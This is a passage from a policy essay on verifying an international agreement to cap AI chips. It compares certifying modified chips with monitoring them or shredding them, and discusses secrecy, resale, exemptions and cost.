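The performance test is fairly easy to defend against this objection. It measures speeds that manufacturers mostly publish already, and the owner could bring the chips to a separate site, as it could with trainer aircraft. The registers could be confidential, like states' declarations to the nuclear inspectorate. Krawec suggests the same for hardware inventories. Harack (2026) argues more generally in *AI Verification* that new tools could make AI rules credible without exposing the secrets of states or companies.

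Laboratory examination is harder to defend because it would reveal the chips' circuits. But much of this secrecy is gone for chips on the open market, since a rival government can buy an H100 and cut it open. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China. The objection is much stronger for chips that a company or a military has never sold. Their owners could keep them off the list, in which case the chips would still count toward the limit.

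### Resale and movement

Certified trainer aircraft usually stayed with an air force at a known base, but chips change hands often, and a truck can carry thousands of them. A buyer might be in a country outside the agreement or might be collecting chips for a state that wants to restore them.

An agreement could keep the 14-day transfer notice for modified chips and ban their sale to countries outside the agreement. Owners would still benefit from certification, because nobody would monitor what their chips were computing. But the paperwork would burden small users. Baker and colleagues suggest that users with few chips could be exempt from custody checks in general.

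Such an exemption would be risky for modified chips. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume, pessimistically, that developers will be able to train large models across many separate sites with little loss of efficiency. If that proves right, a state could combine the chips of many small exempt owners without moving them. Certification would therefore be much better suited to a university or company that planned to keep its chips than to a dealer who planned to sell them.

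### Destroying the chips instead

Destruction is simpler. Nobody can restore a shredded chip, so it would need no later checks, and new methods of attack would not be a concern. Under the draft agreement, a chip leaves the count only if it is destroyed or its owner sends it abroad.

Destroying chips would require some of the same steps. An owner could shred dead or counterfeit modules labeled with the serial numbers of working chips, much as a state might have passed off parts of derelict aircraft as a complete fighter. Inspectors would first have to check the chips' identity and run at least a sample, this time to make sure that they were fast. After that, they would only have to watch the chips being shredded.

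The main argument against destruction is waste. Baker and colleagues use a price of $30,000 for an H100, so 10,000 of them cost $300 million. Modification would save only part of their remaining value, because the modified chips would be much slower.

Monitoring would preserve more of the chips' usefulness than modification, since an owner who accepts monitoring can keep its chips at full speed. Scher and colleagues considered destroying all existing AI chips, which would lengthen the time a state needed to build a dangerous system after breaking the agreement. They concluded that this was not clearly worth the cost, because they think states can track the chips and verify their use. The same argument counts against modifying the chips.

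Modification would therefore mainly appeal to owners who could not accept monitoring, such as an intelligence agency or a hospital with confidential records. The draft already offers sensitive facilities less intrusive monitoring, which would further reduce the number of such owners. For those who remain, a permanent and well-tested modification might be worth the trouble. Most other chips that owners no longer want to run under monitoring should be shredded, because AI chips typically stay in use for only a few years and inspectors would have to keep checking modified ones for as long as they worked.
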